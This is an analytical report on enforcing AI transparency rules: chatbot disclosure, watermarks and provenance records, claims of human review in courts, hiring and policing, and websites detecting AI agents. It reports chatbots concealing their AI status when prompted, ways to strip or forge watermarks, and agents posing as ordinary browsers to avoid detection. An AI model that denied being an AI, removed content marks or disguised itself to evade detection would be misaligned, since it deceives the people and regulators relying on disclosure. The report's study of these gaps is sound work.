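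It isn't clear that any of the disclosure laws would have covered the experiment, even if all of them had been in force:

- The BOT Act applies only to sales and votes, and most of the comments concerned neither.
- The AI Act excludes systems that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's guidelines give the example of researchers testing whether people can tell an AI speaker from a human one. Whether an experiment on people who don't know they are in one would qualify is less certain.
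- The guidelines also don't require disclosure where a human properly reviews the AI's output and sends it as the main party to the conversation. The Zurich researchers said they had checked every comment by hand.

The last exception causes a problem well beyond research. An operator who has a model write every message could claim to have reviewed them all, and an outsider who sees only the messages can't tell whether the claim is true.

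The platform has better evidence than the reader, because it can see when and from where accounts log in and which of them act together. According to the California committee's analysis, Meta took action in the last quarter of 2024 against 1.4 billion accounts it judged to be bots. But that figure doesn't include the bots it missed, and the same analysis cites research in which bots built on modern models set up accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed. The BOT Act doesn't require platforms to look for bots. Epiq's *Not Even Bots Are Safe From California Law Makers* notes that legislators dropped a proposed duty for platforms to take reports of bots and investigate them. If the platform doesn't detect a bot, its operator stays hidden until someone leaks the information or, as in Zurich, confesses.

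### Putting the duty into the model

Gausen and colleagues want to stop operators from deciding whether a chatbot says it is an AI. Under their proposal, *disclosure by design*, a model would plainly state that it is an AI whenever someone directly asks whether it is an AI or a human, whatever role it is playing. It could otherwise stay in character. A companion bot could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which is a question about its role, but not to "Are you a human?"

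Developers could train models to say they are AI when asked, even if a system prompt orders them to conceal it, or attach a filter that recognises the question and corrects the reply. Gausen and colleagues argue that a deployer can leave a label off its website but can't remove behaviour that is part of the model. If this worked, the duty would depend on a small number of developers, and anyone with access to their models could test them, but it doesn't work yet. When the researchers added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the system prompt, models that were also told to conceal it still disclosed less than 25 percent of the time, so the researchers favour changing the model itself.

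Even a perfectly honest model only helps people who ask. In *RealityTest*, only 31 percent of people asked directly, even though the researchers had told them to find out what they were talking to. Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice of their child may never think to ask. A fixed safe phrase that always triggers disclosure would be easier to teach, but Gausen and colleagues reject it, partly because an attacker would know which input to train the model to ignore. A scammer who copies a model's replies into a messaging app by hand can also leave out the disclosure.

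Open-weight models are the hardest case because an operator who runs one on their own computer can retrain it to deny being an AI and remove any filter around it without the developer knowing. The claim that deployers can't strip out disclosure is therefore plausible only while the developer keeps control of the model. A law could require developers to build disclosure in before releasing the files, which would at least stop operators who don't retrain the model from removing the disclosure. The EU's Article 50 applies to open-source chatbots, but the European Commission only encourages, and doesn't require, the makers of open-source models to build in ways of identifying them as AI.

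## Do labels on AI-made content depend on the honesty of whoever publishes it?

Readers can't question a picture the way they can question a chatbot, so the EU's AI Act relies on marks and labels that stay with the content. The company that supplies a generator must put a hidden, machine-readable mark in its output. Anyone who uses a generator professionally must put a visible label on deepfakes. Outsiders can test a generator to check that it adds the hidden mark, but the visible label depends mostly on the publisher's honesty, unless a hidden mark survives to show that AI made the content.

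### A hidden mark and a visible label

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an invented politician therefore counts as a deepfake, even if nobody meant to deceive, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't.

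A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark instead of a label, because people can't see the mark without special software.

| | Hidden mark, Article 50(2) | Visible label, Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Provider of the generator | Professional user of the generator |
| What it covers | Audio, images, video and text | Deepfakes, and some text on public matters (with an exemption for text under human editorial control) |
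| Start date | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | 2 August 2026 |
| Who can see that it's missing | Anyone with the right software | Anyone who already knows that AI made the content |

The later date for older systems comes from amendments that the EU adopted on 29 June, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. So the marking duty has covered every generator in scope only since this week. The maximum fine is the same as for the chatbot duty, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of €15 million and 3 percent of turnover, so a studio with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000.

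Whether a picture needs a label can depend on facts that only the publisher knows. The guidelines exempt deepfakes made in a personal capacity and shared on social media. heise's *AI Transparency* reported that the stricter May draft would have required a label on privately made content that could influence political opinion, once someone posted it on a social platform. Pictures generated before 2 August 2026 don't need a label either. A publisher who admits to using AI can therefore still claim that the picture was made in a personal capacity or before that date.

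### What the code of practice requires

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply with both duties. Providers that follow it mark most content with both digitally signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark hidden in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs neither.

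Providers must also offer a tool, generally free of charge, that detects their marks. They may restrict the tool for plain text to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because text watermarks are less reliable. Fact-checkers now have to upload a picture to each AI company's tool in turn, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

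Deployers who sign must show an "AI" label that people notice without clicking. On a video, the label must appear at the start and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks. An audio deepfake must usually open with a spoken disclaimer. Deployers must also add missing labels when someone sends them a well-supported report.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, 103 as providers and 219 as deployers, with some signing as both (European Commission, 2026). The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but in *EU AI Act* (2026), Faegre Drinker expects authorities to look more closely at companies that haven't signed, for instance by asking them to compare their measures with the code's.

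### How a mark is made, read and lost

**Provenance records.** The signed metadata is a provenance record. IPTC says that only one existing technology, the open standard C2PA, fits the code's description of it. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, explain how it works:

1. The generator computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file.
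2. It writes a record containing the hash and the file's origin, and signs the record with a secret key. Editing software can add signed entries later.
3. To read the record, software computes the hash again and compares the two. It then checks that the signature traces back to an authority it trusts.

It is practically impossible to forge a signature without the key, but the signed record is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and a platform may drop the record when it compresses an upload. Someone who steals a signing key can also attach a valid signature to a false record.

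A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. One method, Tree-Ring, plants a circular pattern in the starting noise. Its detector runs the process backwards to estimate the original noise, then looks for the pattern.

The main method for text uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each new token. The model then favours green tokens slightly. A reader doesn't notice, but a detector with the key can count them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, unmarked text should contain about half green tokens. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

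*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *g* is the number of green ones. A text of 200 tokens with 140 green ones has a *z* of 5.7, which fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would reach by chance. A text of 20 tokens with 14 green ones has the same share of green but a *z* of only 1.8, and about 6 percent of unmarked texts of that length would have at least as many. This is why the code exempts short texts. Paraphrasing removes the watermark gradually, because each replacement word is as likely to be red as green.

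Image watermarks usually survive cropping and compression, but they don't always survive a deliberate attack. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite attacks that cut detection of three leading types of watermark below 50 percent. An attacker may also try to copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it, so the code requires providers to test for copying as well as removal.

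**Missing marks.** A mark that checks out is strong evidence that a particular generator made a picture, but a missing mark is very weak evidence that a person did. Suppose half the pictures on a platform are AI-made, 60 percent of those come from generators that mark their output, and 30 percent of the marks survive editing and upload. Only 18 percent of the AI pictures then still have a mark. If *a* is the share of pictures that AI made and *m* is the share of those that still have a mark, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made is

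*a*(1 − *m*) / (*a*(1 − *m*) + 1 − *a*)

This gives a 45 percent chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made, barely less than the 50 percent someone would have guessed without checking for a mark. If 95 percent of AI pictures kept their marks, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. But that figure is for a typical picture, and someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't mark anything.

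### One picture from two generators

Suppose a consultancy working for a political campaign generates a realistic picture of a flooded polling station and publishes it without a label. The generator's provider follows the code, so the file starts out with a provenance record and a watermark. An employee crops the picture and saves a screenshot, which destroys the record but probably not the watermark.

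The employee then uploads the picture to a social platform. The European Commission doesn't count a platform that only distributes other people's content as a deployer, so the AI Act doesn't require it to label the picture. The guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels, and readers see what looks like an ordinary photograph.

A journalist who knows that the polling station is dry tries several companies' detection tools, and one finds its company's watermark in the picture. Under the code, she can download a signed, timestamped copy of the result with a hash of the file and pass it to the regulator. The consultancy can't credibly claim that a photographer took the picture, but it might still say that it found the picture online and didn't know its origin. The provider may have no record of who made it, because Bontcheva and colleagues leave logging of outputs optional.

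The consultancy could also make the same picture with an open-weight model on its own computer. As with the chatbot duty, Article 50(2) doesn't bind whoever released the bare model. If the consultancy builds its own tool around the model, it probably becomes a provider, because under the guidelines an organisation that develops a system for its own use counts as one. It would then have to add both the hidden mark and the visible label, but nobody outside the consultancy would know that the tool exists.

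This time the journalist's search finds nothing. She could try a detector that doesn't rely on marks, but Bontcheva and colleagues judged such detectors too immature to meet the act's requirements. She can still show that the polling station never flooded, which proves the picture is false but not that AI made it. The labelling duty doesn't apply to fakes made by hand. Unless an employee talks or an authority obtains the consultancy's files, the regulator has only the consultancy's word on whether it used AI.

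### Rules that expect marks to go missing

China and India also give duties to the platform, which sees every upload. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require platforms to check each file's metadata for a hidden mark and sort content by the evidence they find:

| What the platform finds | What its label must convey |
|---|---|
| A hidden mark in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
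| No hidden mark, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The measures therefore treat an uploader's declaration as weaker evidence than a hidden mark. If an uploader removes the mark and declares nothing, the platform can still class the content as "suspected", but only if its software detects signs of AI generation. A good fake from a generator that adds no mark would probably get no label. The measures also let a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a log for at least six months, which could provide evidence against a user who later denies having used AI.

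India's rules, in force since February 2026, require large social media platforms to ask users whether an upload is AI-made, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label the content if either the answer or the check shows that it is. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled AI content through can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to check, but the rules don't improve their detectors, so for the polling station picture from the open-weight model, the check would add little to the consultancy's self-report.

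California's SB 942 is closer to the EU's marking duty. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must also offer users a visible label and the public a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also requires large platforms, from January 2027, to show users the provenance data they find and not to knowingly strip it. This would give a compliant generator's provenance record a better chance of reaching readers, although a screenshot uploaded in place of the original would still lack the record.

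### What a test can show

Tests from before these duties took effect found that most generators and platforms did a poor job of marking AI-made content. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38 percent. The publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on major platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30 percent. That October, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description. These results are too old to show how well companies comply now.

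The tests worked because the testers had made or obtained the content themselves, so they knew it was AI-made. A regulator can check compliance with Article 50(2) in the same way, by generating 300 pictures, cropping and compressing them, and running them through the provider's detector. If the detector recognises all 300, the true failure rate on similar pictures is probably below 1 percent. Signatories must also give authorities their documentation and access to their marking and detection tools, so a false claim about performance is fairly easy to expose.

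It's less clear what result should count as a breach. The code sets no minimum detection rate, and signatories measure their marking against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose that a detector should still recognise at least 70 percent of marked content after six standard edits, while wrongly flagging no more than one in 10,000 unmarked items. A regulator could test this standard directly, but the EU hasn't adopted it.

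No equivalent test exists for Article 50(4). A regulator can see that a publisher's picture has no label, but not whether it needed one. A surviving watermark can show that AI made the picture, and, as with chatbots, an established company's own records may contradict a false account. The duty is therefore enforceable against publishers who use mainstream generators and leave the watermarks in place, but it depends on honesty when an anonymous publisher runs a model at home that adds no watermark.

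## Who can tell whether a person reviewed or made a decision?

Many organisations use AI openly and say that a person checked its work, and several laws impose fewer requirements on them if that is true. An editor who reads an AI-written article carefully and finds nothing wrong publishes the same text as an editor who never opened it, so evidence of review has to come mostly from records of the work. Whoever claims to have done the review usually holds those records.

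| Claim | What would show real review | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| An editor reviewed an AI-written article | Dated edits and fact-checking notes | Publisher |
| A person, not just software, decided a case | What the reviewer opened, and how often reviewers overruled the software | Organisation that made the decision |
| People oversee a high-risk AI system | System logs and records of overrides | Deployer, sometimes the provider |
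| A hiring tool only advises recruiters | Applicants' scores compared with who advanced | Employer and software vendor |
| A lawyer checked an AI-drafted filing | Research history and marked-up drafts | Law firm and legal database company |
| An officer checked an AI-drafted police report | The AI's first draft, the officer's edits and the recording | Police department and vendor, if they saved them |

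### EU rules that depend on a human

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires publishers to label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count, and the text loses the exemption if AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off.

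The code of practice (Bontcheva and colleagues) requires much less proof. Signatories outside the news media must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe their review staff and procedures, but they don't have to document the review of any particular article. News organisations can rely on their existing procedures. Because the European Commission has assessed the code as adequate, a publisher can use it to support a claim of compliance without any record that someone read a given article.

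A regulator could still catch the worst offenders. If a website publishes 200 AI-written articles a day and has one editor, that editor has 2.4 minutes for each article in an eight-hour day, too little to check most of the facts. With ten editors, each article could get 24 minutes, and the regulator would need internal records or a witness to tell whether anyone had reviewed it. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Office has launched tools for reporting suspected breaches, which an employee could use.

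Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. EU data protection authorities say a lender can't avoid the article by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

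The clerk's real contribution is still known mainly to the lender, but a court can make a company prove it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. The lack of evidence therefore counted against Uber.

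Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, though the EU has postponed it for most of them until December 2027. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand the output, override it and stop the system. An inspector can test whether the override works, but not whether anyone would use it. The act also requires the systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match separately, and the log must identify them, though it would not show how carefully they looked.

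### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to judge how much their recruiters rely on software. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an *automated employment decision tool* must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

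Suppose two retailers buy the same software to score job applicants. One says the score is its most important criterion, so it needs an audit. The other says its recruiters give equal weight to the score and to work experience, so it doesn't. If the second retailer's recruiters actually choose whom to interview by score alone, the retailer is breaking the law, but applicants can't distinguish it from a company the law doesn't cover. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 paper, calls employers' discretion over whether they are covered "unfettered".

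This discretion makes it impossible to calculate how many employers break the law. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers. They found published audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers without a published audit might have had no such tool, decided theirs was out of scope, or commissioned an audit and kept it private. The researchers use *null compliance* to mean that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

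The students would have seen the same websites whether the law covered 10 percent of the sample or 80 percent. If it covered 10 percent, about 39 employers, including all 18 with published audits, then 21 had failed to publish and 46 percent had complied. If it covered 80 percent, about 313 employers, again including those 18, then 295 had failed to publish and only 6 percent had complied.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private, because the maximum fine works out at $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost far more. The audits report *impact ratios*, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employer discretion may also explain the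 result.

A longer search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits published by early November 2024, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law doesn't cover all such software, so the gap doesn't measure non-compliance.

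The city has also missed problems in material that companies posted publicly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller, who examined two years of enforcement. The city agency responsible had found one problem when it checked the bias audits posted by 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the agency.

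Better staff work would fix those failures, but it wouldn't expose an employer that wrongly treats its tool as out of scope. The agency has promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration can show how the software scores an applicant, but not how recruiters use the score. The agency would need to compare scores with outcomes to learn that. If the second retailer interviewed 100 of 1,000 applicants and 97 of them were among the 100 highest scorers, its claim to weigh experience equally would look doubtful. The claim could still be true if the software also gives higher scores for experience.

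### How closely people check AI advice

Recruiters who believe they are using their own judgement may still follow the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. No real jobs were at stake, so the figure may not apply to real hiring.

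People may also check less as AI gets better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality on 44 résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI.

A person who agrees with an AI may still have reviewed its decisions carefully. If software is right 98 percent of the time, a careful reviewer should approve about 98 percent of its decisions, while a reviewer who approves without reading will approve 100 percent. The more accurate the software is, the harder it is to tell the two reviewers apart by their approval rates.

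### Review that comes to light through errors

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI* reports that most bankruptcy courts rely on a similar rule and that around 40 other judges have issued their own orders on AI. The University of Alberta's *Selected Canadian Legal Decisions and Directives Regarding Generative AI* quotes an Ontario judge who held in 2025 that lawyers must ensure "human review" of material prepared by AI.

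Canada's Federal Court also requires a declaration when a filing contains AI-generated content. CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* quotes the court's chief justice as saying that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included one. He told Law360 Canada that at conferences, more than half the room raise their hands when asked who uses AI. Some of those lawyers may not use it for filings, but the gap is so large that many filings probably lack a required declaration.

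Courts have mostly discovered unchecked AI drafts because the AI invented something. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotes, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer then submitted more false citations, including some in his response to the court's order to explain the first ones. In February 2026 the judge ruled against his client as a sanction, ending the case, and she later ordered him to pay opposing counsel nearly $39,000, Law360 reports.

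A public database by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,184 court decisions involving content invented by AI by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a legal-technology vendor. Charlotin warns that the database doesn't track the wider use of AI in filings. A lawyer who files an unread AI draft that happens to be accurate won't appear in it.

Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI drafts without reading them, 20 percent contain an invented citation, and opponents or judges notice half of those. Courts then discover 1,000 unread filings. If a better model cuts the share with an invented citation to 1 percent, courts discover only 50, even though lawyers still read none of the drafts. Fewer invented citations are good for the courts, but a lawyer's review should also catch weak arguments and facts that don't fit the client's case, which checking the citations would not reveal.

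Subtler errors are also harder to find. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief weren't in the real cases he cited. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. An opponent has to read the cases to notice that, and may be relying on AI too. Amir (2026), in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, reports that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI to argue.

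Police reports get less scrutiny of this kind because an officer may be the only person who knows what happened off camera. Resch's *Generative Suspicion* describes Draft One, software that turns body-camera audio into a draft report for an officer to edit and sign. One draft placed an officer at a scene where he hadn't been, and prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided to stop accepting AI-assisted reports. The software doesn't save its original drafts, so a defence lawyer can't see what the officer changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to search for their AI-assisted reports. A model statute from New York University's Policing Project would require departments to keep the first draft and an audit trail.

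### Can records and penalties make review checkable?

Defenders of human review can reply that nobody needs to know what a reviewer was thinking. Software can time each review, a second person can repeat a random sample, and the reviewer can be held personally liable for mistakes. Each of these measures helps in different cases.

A short review time is good evidence that an officer didn't review a report, since nobody can read three pages in eight seconds. Having the report open for ten minutes is only weak evidence of review, because the officer may have been doing something else, and it becomes weaker once reviewers know they are being timed. The employer also usually controls the log of these times.

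**Liability.** A signature gives the court a person to punish, which should make many lawyers more careful. Yet Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The rise doesn't prove that penalties fail to deter, because AI use has grown and opponents have learned to look for fake citations. But courts punish the errors they find, so as AI improves, a lawyer who skips the check is less likely to be punished. Suppose checking a brief takes $900 worth of a lawyer's time, and skipping the check carries a 1 percent chance of a $39,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $390, and it falls to $39 if the AI makes a tenth as many errors. Including damage to the lawyer's career would raise both figures.

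A lawyer's certification is more useful if an opponent can check it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 state rule requiring filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Anyone with access to a legal database can test that statement, but they would have to take the lawyer's word for "I reviewed this brief".

A second reviewer can redo a sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the first reviewer approves everything, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain an error the first reviewer missed. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases, there is a 37 percent chance the sample contains no errors, and the second reviewer would need about 300 cases for a 95 percent chance of finding one. The sample therefore has to grow as AI improves.

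Planting errors avoids this problem, much as the hidden phrases did at ICML. If an inspector adds 20 plausible mistakes to a reviewer's files, someone who approves everything will miss all 20, while someone who catches 80 percent of errors will miss about four, however accurate the AI is. Draft One does this crudely by inserting obvious nonsense for the officer to remove, such as a line about a spy network of trained squirrels. This catches an officer who reads nothing, but one who skims could delete that line and still miss a false statement that a colleague was at the scene. Realistic errors would be a better test, provided someone reliably removes them before they reach a court or a job applicant. An outsider would also have to choose the errors and record the results, because a score that an employer publishes from testing its own reviewers is another self-report.

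## Can a website tell that its visitor is an AI agent?

Chatbot disclosure laws protect people who talk to a machine. An agent that compares prices or books a flight for someone deals mostly with websites, where usually no person is present to ask whether it is human. Site owners still have reasons to want to know. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that AI bots use up server capacity, take content without bringing in readers, and can try out stolen passwords.

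A website has more evidence than someone reading a finished text. It receives every request the visitor sends and can use a script to record every click and keystroke. But the company or person running the agent can control much of that evidence.

### What a site sees

Each request for a page includes a *user-agent string* that names the browser or bot. For example, the software that fetches pages for ChatGPT users is identified as "ChatGPT-User". An operator can set the string to anything, including the one Chrome uses, but other evidence is harder to fake.

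| What the site sees | Example | Can the operator choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | "ChatGPT-User", or Chrome's usual string | Yes |
| Network address | A data centre or a home connection | Partly, but an impostor can't normally send from an AI company's own addresses |
| Connection settings | The encryption options that the software offers | Yes, with some skill |
| Browser characteristics | Screen size, fonts, time zone | Mostly |
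| Behaviour | Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | In principle |

Chen, Chen and Karray copied Chrome's connection settings exactly for their study of how sites treat agents, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026). Wang and colleagues found that Skyvern, an open-source agent, reported a New York time zone on a system where four other agents reported Los Angeles. An agent that runs in the user's own browser doesn't need to fake anything, because its address, fonts and screen size are the user's.

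### Polite requests and signed ones

Many sites have a file called *robots.txt*, which lists the bots that may visit and the pages they should avoid. The file doesn't block anything, so it works only if a bot reads it, looks for its own name and obeys. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, call the file a "polite request".

They also found a way to catch bots that give a false name. They set up 20 websites that gave each visiting bot different invented facts, such as that Alice came from New York or from Los Angeles, and then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeatedly gave the facts served to one visitor, it had probably got its material from that visitor. Many of the chatbots relied on visitors that presented themselves as ordinary browsers, and some rotated through several browser names. As with the hidden phrases at ICML,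 the party being checked didn't control the evidence.

AI companies also disagree about whether *robots.txt* applies to agents. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only six developers stated that their crawlers respect *robots.txt*, and 16 made no clear statement about how their agents behave on the web.

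The index found little identification of any kind:

- For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.
- Seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site could check.
- Six explicitly used strings like Chrome's and home or local addresses.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and didn't test the agents' behaviour. Some of the 21 may therefore disclose that they are AI even though their developers haven't documented it. Undocumented disclosure wouldn't help a site much, because the site needs to know in advance what identifier to look for.

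A newer method, **Web Bot Auth**, lets an agent prove who runs it. The agent signs part of each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a key that the operator publishes. Another program can then no longer impersonate the agent just by copying its name.

ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the index that signed its requests. Wang and colleagues report that four of the seven agents they studied didn't take part in Web Bot Auth, and that participating operators can choose when to sign. As with watermarks, a valid signature is strong evidence of where a request came from, but a missing one shows very little. People don't sign their requests either, so a site that turned away all unsigned visitors would also turn away people, unless they had a credential proving they are human.

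### Recognising an agent by how it types

An agent that doesn't identify itself may still be recognisable by its behaviour. *FP-Agent* tested this on a website built for the study, with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. Seven agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each completed 1,000 trials across the three tasks. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers trained a classifier on 80 percent of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

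The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes and falls with each missed or wrong identification. Browser characteristics alone gave a score of 0.82, partly because three of the agents sometimes looked identical. Behaviour alone gave 0.999, and the two together gave 1.

The agents behaved very differently from people. All seven made the mouse pointer jump to whatever they clicked, while people moved it continuously. Three agents pasted text instead of typing it. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, typed, but with an average of only 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. People typed far more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

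The researchers also turned on the free bot-blocking tools from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The tools fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the block probably depended on Manus identifying itself. Comparing these tools with the researchers' classifier is a little unfair to Cloudflare, because the researchers trained the classifier on the same agents it had to recognise and didn't try Cloudflare's paid products.

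In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) got similar results with six agents. They combined behaviour with request timing and connection details, and correctly identified every agent, human and traditional crawler on their own test site. Some agents could be identified before they clicked anything, for instance because they sent combinations of request headers that break the rules browsers follow.

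Detecting agents would be harder for a real shop. When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task it hadn't seen in training, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, though adding browser characteristics kept it above 0.93. The main test also included only about 110 human sessions, and by the usual rule of thumb, finding no errors in that many is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 3 percent. At that rate, a shop with a million human visits a day could block more than 25,000 of them.

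The differences may also fade, because they come from how developers built the agents rather than from anything agents can't do. Skyvern's code sets a gap of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, which a developer could replace with irregular, humanlike delays. Claude for Chrome normally filled in text fields without pressing any keys, but it typed when the researchers' prompt told it to. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the agents was trying to evade detection. Their results show how well a site can recognise agents that aren't hiding, and they expect an arms race.

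### What an honest name costs

Agents have a good reason to hide. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues requested pages from 4,705 of the most visited websites under 15 identities. In the main test, they changed only the user-agent string and counted a refusal only if the site served the page to Chrome at about the same time.

| Name given in the request | Sites that refused |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
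| A research bot that names no known company | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI | 26.2% |

About one in five sites refused a visitor that called itself ChatGPT's fetcher but served an otherwise identical browser that didn't. Sites refused Googlebot at least as often, so the refusals weren't only about AI.

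The researchers then used Anthropic's real fetcher, which sends the name Claude-User from addresses that Anthropic publishes, to try to open 180 pages that had blocked their own version. It retrieved 77 percent of them. The sites blocked 2 percent, and the fetcher skipped another 14 percent because of *robots.txt* or an opt-out. If whole sites behave like these pages, the real fetcher would fail on roughly 4 percent of sites instead of 17.7 percent.

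Most of the refusals therefore seem to be aimed at a name that the site can't verify. That is reasonable, since the researchers' "ChatGPT-User" really was an impostor, but an honest agent's name can easily be unverifiable too. If Atlas gave OpenAI's name from a customer's home computer, its address wouldn't match any range that OpenAI publishes. About eleven times as many sites refused the research bot as refused Firefox, and a small developer who truthfully names an unfamiliar bot is in the same position as the research bot.

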